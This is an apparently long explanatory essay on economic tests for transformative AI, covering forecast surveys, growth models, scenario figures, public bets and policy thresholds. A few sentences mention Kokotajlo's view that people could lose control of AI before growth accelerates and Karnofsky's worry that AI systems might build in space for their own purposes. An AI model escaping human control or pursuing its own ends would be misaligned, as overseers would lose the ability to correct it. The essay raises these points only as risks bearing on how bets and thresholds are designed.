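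High electricity use doesn't show that the computing is useful. Bitcoin mining uses a lot of electricity, but few people think it has transformed the economy. Low use is ambiguous too, because more efficient chips and software let AI do more work with the same power. Energy use is a better indicator of explosive growth in physical goods. If output grew by 30 per cent a year and the energy needed per unit fell by 10 per cent a year, energy use would still grow by 17 per cent a year and quadruple in about nine years. Without such a rise, it would be hard to believe that physical output was growing explosively.

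### Early warnings and false alarms

Early indicators predict effects, and the prediction can fail at any step between a new ability and a changed economy, whereas late indicators record effects after most of those steps have happened. Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of transforming the economy within ten years, and an early indicator passes its threshold in 80 per cent of cases where the transformation is coming and 30 per cent of cases where it isn't. If the indicator passes its threshold, the chance of transformation is still only 23 per cent. With a late indicator that is equally sensitive but gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of cases where no transformation is coming, the chance is 82 per cent.

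Whether it is worth waiting for more certain evidence depends on what people fear. Someone planning for unemployment can probably watch wages and jobs for a few years before acting. If Kokotajlo is right about the order of events, someone trying to keep control of AI can't wait for that evidence, because it would arrive after the point of no return.

Combining early indicators helps only if their false alarms have different causes. When companies borrow heavily to build data centres, interest rates and electricity use can rise together, so a rise in both is little more evidence of transformative AI than a rise in one. A large fall in the labour share would add more evidence, because a building boom alone would create jobs for electricians and construction workers.

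## What experts disagree about when they forecast AI's effects

Bond yields are an indirect guide to what people expect from AI, because inflation and government borrowing move them too. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people directly in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The survey took eight hours on average.

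Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but not all of them answered, and those who did may not be typical. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those on the invitation list, and only two came from the list of well-known names. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to correct for this, but this changed the results little.

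### Growth forecasts under three scenarios

Each person gave an overall forecast for the US economy, then separate forecasts for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can.
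- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counts as having an ability only if it can use it as cheaply and reliably as people can. The scenarios don't specify how widely people use AI, so forecasters had to judge that themselves.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6 per cent chance and moderate or rapid progress 61.4 per cent (47.4 for moderate and 14.0 for rapid). Yet their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5 per cent a year for both 2025–29 and 2045–49, slightly above most official forecasts and close to the recent average. The table gives the median forecasts for around 2050.

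| | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid progress | TFP growth, overall | TFP growth, rapid progress | Labour-force participation, overall | Labour-force participation, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
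| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

No group's median forecast comes near 30 per cent growth, even assuming that machines surpass people at most tasks two decades earlier. TFP growth of 2.5 per cent would also fall a little short of three times its long-run average. The effect on work is larger. About 62 per cent of adults now have a job or are looking for one. With slow progress, economists expect this to fall to 59.2 per cent by 2050, mostly because the population is ageing. With rapid progress, they expect 55 per cent. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference between the two forecasts to AI and put it at roughly 10 million workers.

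The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that companies take decades to adopt a major technology, as they did with electricity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing, trade wars and, in the rapid scenario, social unrest. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030 but a less convincing one for 2050, because the same economists expect generative AI to assist with 62 per cent of working hours by then if progress is rapid.

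The medians also don't show how uncertain the economists were. For 2045–49, if AI progresses rapidly, the typical economist gave a 10 per cent chance of growth below 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of growth above 7 per cent. The survey covered only two five-year periods, so a burst of growth in the 2030s would fall between them. It also displayed past growth rates prominently, which Karger and colleagues admit may have moved the forecasts closer to those rates.

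### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published forecasts. Acemoglu's, at 0.07 percentage points a year, is at the low end. The high end includes 18 per cent growth, from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines can do all work within 20 years, and 30 per cent, from Epoch AI's GATE model. Some of the forecasts are for TFP and others for total output, but converting them to a common measure would not close the gap.

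Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", a claim that Karger and colleagues quote and dispute. In Cunningham's view, Acemoglu and Korinek would predict similar growth if they agreed on what AI will be able to do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* divides the same disagreement into three questions: which jobs AI can automate, how much friction slows its use, and whether it can automate innovation. Of these, only the question about friction is mainly about economics.

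Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim by pooling all the economists' forecasts, including the range each person thought possible, and dividing the total spread into four parts. These are the results for growth in 2025–29.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement among economists within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
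| Disagreement among economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from uncertainty. Disagreement accounts for only 16.4 per cent of it, and nearly all of that disagreement remains when the economists assume the same progress in AI. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

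That conclusion is probably too strong. Economists who assume the same AI progress can still disagree about immigration, ageing or the next recession, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about AI's effects. Slow and moderate progress together have a probability of 86 per cent, so much of the measured disagreement is about fairly ordinary economies.

Disagreement about the pace of AI also can't change growth forecasts much among people who think AI has small effects. Suppose an economist expects growth of 2.4 per cent without rapid progress and 3.3 per cent with it. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 7 to 20 per cent, roughly the range of the middle half of economists' estimates, would raise her overall forecast by only 0.12 percentage points. If she instead expected 30 per cent growth with rapid progress, the same change would add 3.6 points.

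The survey has more direct evidence that disagreement about economics matters. The middle half of economists' forecasts for 2025–29 ran from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent with slow AI progress and from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent with rapid progress, a range more than twice as wide. Some of the extra spread may come from differing ideas of what "rapid" means, though the written answers suggest that most people read the scenarios alike. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than the survey's respondents did, but its economic forecasts were hardly different.

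Cunningham also compared different people than Karger and colleagues did. Cunningham's list ranges from Acemoglu to Epoch AI, while the calculation above compares economists with one another. To see what separates the extremes, we have to look at their models.

### Machines that build machines

Growth models often predict explosive growth once machines can do nearly all work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* notes that two well-known reports, one by Tom Davidson and one by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both define explosive growth as world output growing by 30 per cent a year.

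In an ordinary economy, extra machines bring diminishing returns because the number of workers limits how many machines are useful. If capital earns a third of income, doubling the machines while keeping the same workers raises output by only about 26 per cent. But if machines can do the workers' jobs too, doubling the machines doubles output. Part of that output can go into building more machines, so the process feeds itself, as with Trammell's robots. The formula is the same except for an allowance for wear:

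growth = *s* × *A* − δ

Here *s* is again the share of output invested, *A* is now the yearly output from a dollar's worth of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year.

Replacing workers with machines would not by itself raise growth to 30 per cent a year. In Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, capital is worth about 3.5 years of output and wears out at 5 per cent a year. If machines can do all the work, that ratio holds and the economy invests a quarter of its output, growth is 0.25 ÷ 3.5 − 0.05, or about 2 per cent a year. For 30 per cent growth, a dollar's worth of machines would have to produce $1.40 of output a year, and so pay for itself in under nine months. Software running on cheap chips might produce that much, but an economy also needs buildings, power stations and robots.

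The improvement could come from machines that also do the research. Higher output would then fund more research, which would make the machines better and raise *A*, so the growth rate would keep rising. Suppose output first doubles in eight years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The times add up to 16 years, so output in the model becomes infinite by year 16. Nobody expects infinite output. Something outside the model, such as a shortage of energy or materials, would have to stop the acceleration.

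GATE combines these effects and predicts growth of 30 per cent a year by 2035 under its standard settings. It also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at about $25 trillion. That is about 56 times the $448 billion that, according to Karger and colleagues, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent on capital that year. Either investors spent far too little or the model leaves out reasons for caution. Cunningham quotes Erdil, GATE's lead author, as saying that he doesn't personally predict average US growth of 30 per cent over the next ten years.

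Besiroglu's best argument, in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, is historical. Growth today is much faster than before the Industrial Revolution, he points out, and farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers had. Poorer countries catching up with richer ones have also often grown by more than 10 per cent a year. Their growth shows that people can build factories and roads very quickly when they know what to build, but it is weaker evidence about the richest countries, which would also have to invent the technology.

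AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who says that 20 per cent annual growth would compress about 90 years of progress into a decade. He doubts that growth models still work so far outside the conditions they describe. That is a reason to distrust the prediction of such fast growth, but it doesn't show that growth will be slow.

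### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a model in which explosive growth is also possible but arrives late. Production requires every one of many tasks. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are weak links, meaning that the scarcest ones limit total output however abundant the others become.

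Suppose machines supply unlimited amounts of tasks that make up a share *x* of costs, while the amount of every other task stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of:

(1 − *x*)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks in unlimited supply | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
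| 99% | 4.6 times | 100 times | 100 million times |

Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP, so at an elasticity (σ) of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only 2 per cent richer. At the same elasticity, automating half of all tasks would double output, or could raise it fourfold if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. As the table shows, the results depend heavily on σ, which economists can't measure precisely. Anthropic's paper uses 0.5, reports estimates both below and above 1, and notes that Jones and Tonetti assume a value below 0.5.

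Jones and Tonetti chose the rest of their numbers by studying American industry since 1950. A firm switches a task from a person to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains almost nothing at first. It gains later because the machine improves faster than the person, by at least 3 percentage points a year in their estimates. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

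They then projected two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy improve as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. The second path passes some thresholds well before then. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

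These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". In their January 2026 draft, machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, compared with 3 in the version two months later. Faster growth in the January draft made output only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and 19 per cent higher by 2060, though they warned that the numbers would change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, uses the draft's 4 per cent figure to show how much economists and AI researchers disagree, and attributes the disagreement largely to their views on weak links.

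Someone who expects explosive growth can accept Jones and Tonetti's whole model and still disagree with them about the dates. In the model, growth explodes when machines take over the last weak links. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because he thinks automation will happen sooner than they assume. The model's historical calibration may also be a poor guide to AI. A combine harvester automated a few farm tasks and could not learn the next one, but a system that can learn almost any task might remove many weak links at about the same time.

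The best reply to Davidson's forecast is that people have repeatedly underestimated what remains after a machine takes over the obvious part of a job. The economist Ben Jones, quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, argued that the better technologies get, the more people struggle with whatever those technologies can't do. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. It adds that weak links could delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because an attack on a single link, such as the financial system, can damage everything that depends on it.

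### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Moll and Imas also accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, and note that an undergraduate growth model can produce it. They are answering specific predictions, such as growth of 10 to 15 per cent from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. They argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years requires five things to be true at once:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
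- People keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of on things that still need human contact, scarce materials or untidy human work.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

If each of the five conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be about a third. But they are not independent. AI good enough to automate the whole economy could probably automate research too, so the true chance would be higher. The fifth condition may not even be necessary for a short burst, since capital replacing labour is enough to accelerate growth in their textbook example.

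The second condition is the hardest to dismiss. It covers weak links as well as the new goods that Trammell describes, and it can fail even if AI does everything its developers hope. The third condition is less certain. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas cites the writer Martin Ford, who argues that mass-market production must decline after widespread automation because workers are also the customers. But the owners of the machines could spend the money themselves or invest it in more machines. Ford's outcome requires that they do neither, or that governments fail to make up the shortfall in spending.

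### Three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic paper, by Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors, gives figures for growth and jobs, as well as total factor productivity, under its three scenarios. It defines cognitive workers as people in management, professional, sales and office jobs. Its growth rates are for the year to January 2030.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
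| Share of all tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | – | 35% | 57% | More than 100% |
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Unemployment rate, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment rate, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

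The paper gives no probabilities for the three scenarios and says the data so far can't rule out any of them. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Growth could be faster than the model projects because it leaves out robots and much of the feedback from AI research to further automation, or slower because it leaves out the fall in spending that might follow from lost wages.

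Even the extreme scenario depends partly on how readily investors supply capital, because more than half of its extra output comes from additional capital. Under the standard assumption about investors' response, GDP in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI. If they respond weakly, GDP is 21 per cent higher and average wages are 9 per cent lower than without AI.

The authors also asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do by 2030, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. With these answers as inputs, the model gives median growth of 5.3 per cent in the final year. Yet when Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median was 2.4 per cent a year for 2025–29, and 3.5 per cent even assuming rapid AI progress. The samples and periods differ, and the model may exaggerate AI's effects. But the gap suggests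 that people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, and rely on the usual rate instead.

### Facts and words

Charles Jones is an author of both the model in which growth reaches 2.5 per cent by 2075 and the scenario in which it reaches 15.4 per cent by 2030. Both treat tasks as weak links. Their results differ mainly because the extreme scenario assumes that AI takes over work much faster, which supports Cunningham's reading. Acemoglu's low estimate also rests partly on his assumption that AI will affect fewer than 5 per cent of tasks within ten years.

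Moll and Imas fit Karger and colleagues' conclusion better, because they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and still expect single-digit growth. Revising their view of AI would therefore change their forecasts little, but a revised view could change Acemoglu's forecast a great deal.

Part of the dispute is only about which numbers deserve strong words.

| Growth per year | Source of the figure | Years to double | Description |
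|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Economists' forecast for 2045–49 with rapid progress (Karger and colleagues) | 20 | Large, but with historical parallels |
| 4–5% | The more reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years (Moll and Imas) | 14–18 | Already massive |
| 5.4% | Substantial scenario (Anthropic) | 13 | More significant than the internet |
| 15.4% | Extreme scenario (Anthropic) | Under 5 | Transforms the economy |
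| 30% | Davidson's definition, also used by Erdil and Besiroglu (Foundation for American Innovation) | 2.6 | Explosive |

Moll and Imas write as sceptics, but their baseline is higher than the growth the median economist expects even if machines surpass people at most tasks. It is also close to the 5.3 per cent that AI experts forecast for 2045–49 if AI progresses rapidly. These groups could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether AI had been transformative, because 5 per cent growth is massive by one standard and a sixth of what the other requires.

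Forecasts of 5 per cent and 30 per cent conflict however "transformative" is defined. Once the figures were in, economists could tell which forecast was wrong, even if they still disagreed about whether 5 per cent counts as transformative.

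## Thresholds for bets, forecasts and policy

Some people who disagree about AI's effects have agreed on bets that specify a statistic, a threshold and a date, so official figures can usually show who was right.

### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon registered their wager on Long Bets, a website for public predictions. The stakes are only $400, and Brynjolfsson calls the wager "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*. He wins if output per hour in US private business outside farming grows by an average of more than 1.8 per cent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. That threshold seemed high because the average for the 2010s was only 1.1 per cent, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*.

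Brynjolfsson is well ahead. The latest Bureau of Labor Statistics release gives growth of 2.3 per cent a year for the 27 quarters since the end of 2019, or 16.6 per cent in total. Ten years at 1.8 per cent comes to 19.5 per cent. To win, he needs growth over the remaining 13 quarters to exceed an annual rate of:

(1.018^10 ÷ 1.023^6.75)^(1/3.25) − 1 = 0.8%

| Growth per year until the end of 2029 | Ten-year average | Winner |
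|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (the rate since 2019) | 2.3% | Brynjolfsson |
| 1.5% (the rate for 2007–2019) | 2.0% | Brynjolfsson |
| 1.1% (the rate for the 2010s) | 1.9% | Brynjolfsson |
| 0.5% | 1.7% | Gordon |

Fourteen forecasters gave him a 66 per cent chance in Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*. That looks low on these figures.

But a win for Brynjolfsson would be poor evidence about AI, since he could win even if growth fell back at once to its rate in the 2010s. His supporters also disagree about the cause of the growth. Daniel Rock, his co-author on the J-curve, expects him to win but thinks the statistics probably reflect the machine learning of the 2010s, because generative AI is still too new to show up in them. Luck, in his CSIS article, credits firms' release of surplus workers. Gordon would lose the bet whichever explanation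 is right. Gordon could also have won in a decade when AI helped a good deal. If growth without AI had been 1.1 per cent and AI had added half a percentage point, the total of 1.6 per cent would still have been below the 1.8 per cent threshold.

The wording also doesn't specify which version of the data counts. In March 2026 BLS raised its average for the period since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, which doubled Brynjolfsson's margin over 1.8. In January, *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, put output per hour for the third quarter of 2025 at 117.96 (2017 = 100). By August it showed 118.88 for the same quarter, 0.8 per cent higher. A revision of that size changes average growth over ten years by less than 0.1 points, but it could change the result of a bet on a single year's growth by 0.8 points.

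### Moll's bet

Moll and his fellow bettor, Andrew Ho, wrote much more detailed terms with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen in August 2026. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above its "previous peak", the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier.

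MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 per cent. Its members might reasonably want better odds, because an extra dollar is worth less to people who have become much richer. The terms adjust the stakes for inflation but not for this. (MacAskill's own winnings would go to a charity.)

US output grew by about 2.2 per cent over the past year, and output per person grew by less, so growth would have to rise about sevenfold for Moll to lose. But he could win even in an economy that hardly anyone would call normal. If output per person grew by 14 per cent in every year from 2027 to 2033, Americans would be 2.5 times as rich and Moll would still win the bet.

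He could also lose for reasons unrelated to AI, because a high threshold rules out most other causes of growth but not all. US real output grew by about 18 per cent in 1941 and 19 per cent in 1942, or more than 15 per cent per person, as the country armed for war.

### Bets and questions about the world economy

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has made two bets on world output. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes the first, which he loses to the researcher Matthew Barnett if real gross world product exceeds 130 per cent of its previous yearly peak before 2043. Caplan expects bottlenecks such as building permits to prevent this, and asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when permits take a decade. Doubling in a year is growth of 100 per cent, more than three times the 30 per cent threshold in the bet.

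Caplan and Barnett set the stakes as amounts invested in an index of US shares, because Caplan thought $2,000 would be trivial by 2043 if Barnett was right. Barnett has a similar bet with Ted Sanders, but he can also win that one if world energy consumption rises 30 per cent above its previous peak. This second condition makes the bet less dependent on price indices, though Barnett could then win because of an energy-intensive building boom.

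Caplan's second bet is with Karnofsky, whose definition of transformative AI started the discussion. Under the terms Caplan gives in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half that level. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Growing fourfold in 20 years takes an average of 7.2 per cent a year, about a quarter of the 30 per cent in Cotra's definition. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

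Forecasting sites ask similar questions of larger groups. Aldred and Barnett (2023) asked Metaculus users *When will we have transformative AI?*, and in late 2025 the estimate from 164 forecasters was September 2043. On a separate Metaculus question about when world real GDP will "first exceed 130% of its highest level from any previous year", 114 forecasters gave January 2055, more than 11 years later.

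Different people answered the two questions, but the definition could easily produce a gap of this size. Barnett has elsewhere counted AI as transformative if world output or energy use exceeds 130 per cent of its previous peak, or if fewer than a billion people remain alive. Because any one of these is enough, the expected date can't be later than it would be for growth alone. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives Barnett's reason for expecting fast growth, which is that automating labour is likely to cause a productivity explosion later this century.

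Kiely (2020) asked on Metaculus whether world output will double within a four-year period before 2050, and forecasters gave it a 43 per cent chance. Another Metaculus user, nostramus, drafted a question that quotes Cotra's definition, including her calculation that growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year would more than double the world economy within four years of the software's development. Her calculation assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. A question that asked only whether output doubled within four years would omit this condition, so slow adoption could make the answer no even if the software had been developed.

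### What the wording has to cover

| | Brynjolfsson–Gordon | Moll and Ho against MacAskill's side | Caplan–Barnett | Caplan–Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | United States | United States | World | World |
| Period | Average over 2020–2029 | Any quarter to the end of 2033 | Any year before 2043 | Any year to the end of 2044 |
| Can a rebound win it? | Unlikely over ten years | No | No | No |
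| Winner if output collapses | Depends on output per hour | Moll and Ho | Caplan | Karnofsky, if it falls by half |
| Must AI be the cause? | No | No | No | No |

Moll's terms are the most careful about revisions. If a release shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the bettors wait for the Bureau of Economic Analysis's third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions don't reopen a settled bet. These rules slightly favour MacAskill's side, because a quarter that just misses the threshold in one release may pass in a later one, while a qualifying figure above 15.5 per cent settles the bet at once.

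**Rebounds.** In the second quarter of 2021, US output was about 12 per cent higher than a year earlier, because much of the economy had shut down in the spring of 2020. This recovery would have counted as transformative under a threshold of 10 per cent year-on-year growth. Measuring growth from the previous peak avoids this. If output falls by 20 per cent and then grows by 30 per cent, it is only 4 per cent above its previous peak.

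A growth threshold can apply to one country or to the world. The prediction market question *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* counts any highly developed country with more than two million people. Ireland's GDP grew by about 25 per cent in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there. Without the words "due to AI", a similar accounting change could resolve the question as yes. World output is harder for one country to distort, but its growth rate depends on how statisticians convert currencies. Giving more weight to poorer countries, where a dollar buys more, usually raises measured world growth by around half a percentage point.

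A brief burst of growth can meet a test based on any single year but disappear in a long average. Karnofsky's test depends on the level of output, so it doesn't matter whether growth is steady or sudden, but the test could take years longer to settle.

**Attribution.** The words "due to AI" would exclude Ireland's accounting change, but somebody then has to judge the cause. The question's instructions are to wait for an analysis by a body such as the IMF or for "economic consensus". Economists still disagree about what caused the much smaller acceleration in US productivity since 2022, so a consensus may not form in time. The four wagers leave AI out of the test, which makes them easier to settle but makes the result weaker evidence about AI.

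**Catastrophe.** If AI caused a disaster that halved world output, Moll and Caplan would win their growth bets against people who had correctly expected AI to be transformative. Karnofsky's wording prevents this, though he would also win if a nuclear war unrelated to AI halved output. Nobody could collect on a bet after human extinction, however it was worded, so the odds in such bets are a poor guide to how likely people think extinction is.

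**Problems with official figures.** Karnofsky worried that AI systems might build huge amounts in space for their own purposes and that official figures would leave this production out. Caplan, who is also the judge of their bet, agreed to count it. Moll's bettors worried that statisticians might someday count AI systems as people, so their bet will use the human population even if that happens. They plan to choose a neutral arbiter if the result is ambiguous.

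### Policies that wait for a number

A law could specify a threshold at which a policy takes effect. Trammell argues that if AI speeds up the economy more than it speeds up legislation, governments will need to agree on their responses in advance. His example is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Some people want one because they expect wages to fall and robots to become a large source of tax revenue. Others think it would be a mistake to introduce one before either has happened. Both groups might accept a law under which payments start to rise only if capital's share of income passes, say, 80 per cent.

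The idea has precedents. US states already extend unemployment benefits automatically when enough of their workers are claiming them.

An 80 per cent threshold for capital's share would almost never give a false alarm, but the alarm could come very late. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 52.7 per cent of output in US business outside farming, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Their share would have to fall to 20 per cent to meet the threshold. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers receive about 45 per cent of national income in 2030, when nearly 18 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed.

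The labour share may also be the wrong measure. If output quadrupled while workers' share fell from 52.7 to 20 per cent, their total pay would still rise by about half. Unemployment or a typical worker's real pay would better measure the hardship that the payments are meant to relieve. A law would also have to specify which data series to use, because the weights in the Bureau's TFP figures imply a labour share of about 62 per cent for 2025, more than nine points above the Bureau's headline figure.

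Trammell suggests a similar compromise for safety rules, which could take effect once AI crosses a threshold. He mentions President Biden's executive order on AI and California's SB 1047, which based their thresholds on features of the AI model. Neither is now in force. He thinks a well-chosen economic index might track the relevant abilities better than those features, but warns that a badly chosen one might not, and he doesn't propose a specific index. A test of ability seems better for safety rules because, if Kokotajlo is right that people could lose control of AI before growth accelerates, an economic threshold would bring the rules into force too late.

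The Congressional Budget Office has counted on a productivity gain from AI before it appears, which is nearly the opposite of what Trammell recommends. CSIS reports the office's estimate that a lasting 0.1-percentage-point change in productivity growth alters federal borrowing by about $300 billion over ten years. A conditional budget would hold back any spending that depends on the gain until several years of data had confirmed it. Luck wants the government to invest in better data first. He points to the AI DATA Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would expand federal data collection on AI and require an annual report on its effects on workers.

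Where to set a threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *C* be the cost of acting when no transformation is coming and *D* the cost of failing to act when one is. Acting is worthwhile if the chance of a transformation is greater than:

*C* ÷ (*C* + *D*)

If acting needlessly costs $300 billion and failing to act when needed costs $900 billion, the government should act once the chance that action is needed exceeds 25 per cent. Collecting better data costs little, so it makes sense even when that chance is low. A large permanent payment needs stronger evidence, though payments that grow gradually with the index reduce the cost of both mistakes. The law should specify when payments stop, or a temporary shock could make them permanent.

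### One economy, many verdicts

Suppose AI changes a rich country as follows over ten years:

- Output grows by 5 per cent a year, up from 2, and TFP by 2.5 per cent, up from 1. The population grows by 1 per cent a year, so output per person grows by about 4 per cent.
- Capital grows as fast as output and earns half of national income.
- The average adult's paid work falls from 22 hours a week to 20, and housework falls by another two hours. Because the population is growing, total hours worked hardly change.
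- Free AI services provide extra consumer surplus, which rises each year by 2 per cent of output.
- Life expectancy rises from 80 to 82.5 years.
- After a three-month trial, employers would hire machines for jobs that account for 60 per cent of pay.
- The country produces a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world grows by 3.3 per cent a year.

The growth figures are consistent, since 2.5 + (½ × 5) + (½ × 0) = 5.

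| Test | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines pass for half of jobs, weighted by pay (Mann) | 60% | Yes |
| Output per hour grows by over 1.8% a year (Brynjolfsson–Gordon) | 5% | Yes |
| Irreversible change in most important aspects of life (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | Hard to measure | Arguable |
| Growth of 30% a year if people used AI fully (Cotra) | Nobody can observe it | Depends on the model |
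| TFP growth at least triples (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 2.5 times | No |
| Output per person 15% above its peak (Moll's bet) | 4% | No |
| World growth above 10% a year (Mann) | 3.7% | No |
| World output doubles in four years (Christiano) | 19 years | No |
| World output quadruples in 20 years (Caplan–Karnofsky) | 2.1 times | No |
| Growth including consumer surplus above 10% a year | About 7% | No |
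| Jones and Klenow's welfare index grows by over 10% a year | About 6% | No |
| Adults move ten hours a week to other uses within ten years | 4 hours | No |
| Capital's share passes 80% (Trammell's example) | 50% | No |

After ten years these people are 48 per cent richer, work less and live longer. Moll and Imas would call the country's growth massive, but that growth fails most of the tests. It would pass the TFP test if the country's earlier TFP growth rate had been 0.6 per cent, as in the United States in 2007–2019.

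### Any, all or separate

If meeting any one test were enough, this economy would count as transformed. That rule is unlikely to miss a real transformation, but each added test raises the chance of a false alarm. In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, a bet that illustrates this risk. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists 17 conditions for a "normal economy". DeBoer would win only if all of them hold on 14 February 2029, so Alexander would win if even one fails.

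DeBoer wanted to replace vague terms such as AGI with accepted economic indicators, and most of his limits are very generous. Real GDP could grow by up to 35 per cent in three years, or 10.5 per cent a year, without deBoer losing the bet. But he also loses if any one "occupational category" sheds half its jobs. Kling thinks, in *AI and the Economy*, that this condition may have been rash. Manifold users noticed that the term could refer either to major groups of occupations or to narrow ones such as interpreters and translators. On the narrow reading, the whole economy could count as abnormal because demand for translators collapsed, but might still count as normal if it grew about twice as fast as in the boom of the late 1990s.

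Manifold users gave deBoer a 60 per cent chance of winning. If the 17 conditions were independent and equally likely to hold, a failure chance of only 3 per cent for each would produce that figure. Some would probably fail together, since a deep slump would affect jobs, shares and output at once.

Requiring every test to be met reduces false alarms but misses more real transformations. If six independent tests each detect 90 per cent of real transformations and give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, requiring all six would almost eliminate false alarms but detect only about 53 per cent of real transformations.

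| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a real transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test is enough | 26% | One in a million |
| All six are required | Almost zero | 47% |

Real measures overlap, so the difference would be smaller. But some combinations could never be met. A catastrophe that halves output can't also produce 30 per cent growth, so a rule that requires both would miss every transformation.

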